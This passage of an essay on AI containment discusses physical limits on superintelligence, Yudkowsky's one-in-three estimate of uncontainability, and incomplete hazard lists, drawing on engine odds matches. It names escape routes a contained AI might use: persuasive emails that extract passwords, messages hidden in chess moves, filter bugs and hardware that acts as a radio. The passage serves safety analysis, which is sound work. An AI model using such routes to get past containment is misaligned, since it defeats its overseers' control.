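Premise 4 is meant to close this gap. However intelligent an AI is, it must get its energy from somewhere, and any heat engine it designs must obey the same limit on efficiency as ours. So its power stations might look familiar, and its advice on making paperclips would probably include buying good equipment and building factories near sources of metal. It also could not design a perfect fusion reactor without experiments. These expectations are reasonable for engineering problems whose mechanics we know well, but our knowledge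 of them may be incomplete, as it was for the eleventh-century observers of the air conditioner.

Physical limits are much less useful for ruling out harms that need little energy or material. An email that persuades an employee to reveal a password takes no more energy to send than one that fails. Conservation of energy doesn't help us decide whether such an email exists, and neither does AlphaZero's frequent use of familiar openings. Chess is good evidence that intelligence has limits, but it isn't good evidence of where those limits are in a domain whose rules we don't know.

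### The one-in-three figure

Yudkowsky put the chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable at one in three or more if its options are more complicated than the proof-only AI's. On Arbital, this estimate makes more precise the claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all we know.

Arbital labels the article a work in progress, and the article contains no derivation. The argument that most real things are connected to many others does not support one-third over one-tenth or two-thirds. Anecdotes like the evolved radio don't either, because they don't show how often designers miss something. The odds bots are evidence that experts underestimate programs, but only within known rules.

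It is also unclear which systems the figure covers. A superintelligence that can only choose legal chess moves seems to have simpler options than one that can only produce mathematical proofs. But people would watch the chess games, which could carry a hidden message, whereas nobody reads the other AI's proofs. Arbital has no measure of complexity that would settle the comparison.

The figure is best read as a judgment about where the burden of proof lies. It is a lower limit, and a modest one for anyone who thinks almost all real-world domains are rich. It is not a probability of disaster, since a system could have options we have not thought of and never use them to do harm.

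For many decisions, the exact chance that a system is uncontainable hardly matters. Suppose developers will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster from options they overlooked. If the chance that the system is uncontainable is one in three, they need good evidence that an uncontainable system would cause a disaster no more than 0.3 per cent of the time. If it is one in thirty, the limit is 3 per cent. Either way, they need a reason to trust the system that doesn't depend on containing it. They could do without that reason only if the chance of uncontainability were below one in a thousand, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify so low an estimate for a system that talks to people.

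Yudkowsky also advises flagging every place where a safety argument assumes that the agent's options are narrow, and this advice doesn't depend on the figure. A safety argument for a chess system behind a filter that passes only legal moves would have three such assumptions to flag: that the filter has no exploitable bugs, that nobody will act on a message hidden in the moves, and that the system cannot use any other effect of its hardware.

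### Which lists of hazards can be complete

Developers who want to show that a system is safe often start by listing the harms it could cause. If the system is confined to a formal game, they can defend that list as complete. In logical Go, every possible game consists of legal moves, and the worst outcome for the opponent is losing by the maximum margin. Making the board a hundred times larger would not lengthen the list.

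Events outside the chess itself affected some results in the odds matches. In Jerusalem, one player who was about to force a draw entered the wrong move on the computer, and the organisers awarded the draw anyway. Another game ended in a draw because a computer crashed. In January 2025, Leela forfeited a game when a Windows update restarted its machine.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) sets out the terms for a public challenge in March 2026. Wins caused by the engine crashing, disconnecting or stalling do not count, and the prize is withheld if there is evidence of cheating. These terms are sensible, but they cover only problems that somebody had met or imagined, and the organisers could not use the rules of chess to check whether they had missed any.

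Developers of a system that acts on people and computers have the same problem with higher stakes. If the system can only press one button, they can list its actions in one line, but they still have to find out what the button is connected to. If it can write any message, they can't tell from the number of possible messages whether they have missed a kind of harm. In both cases, their list of hazards includes only what they thought of, so it should leave room for harms that nobody has listed.

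Cutting a connection can therefore be more useful than adding an entry to the list. Unplugging a network cable prevents every harm that would have travelled through it, including those nobody imagined. Engineers would still have to check that the machine had no other way onto the network, such as a circuit that could act as a radio.
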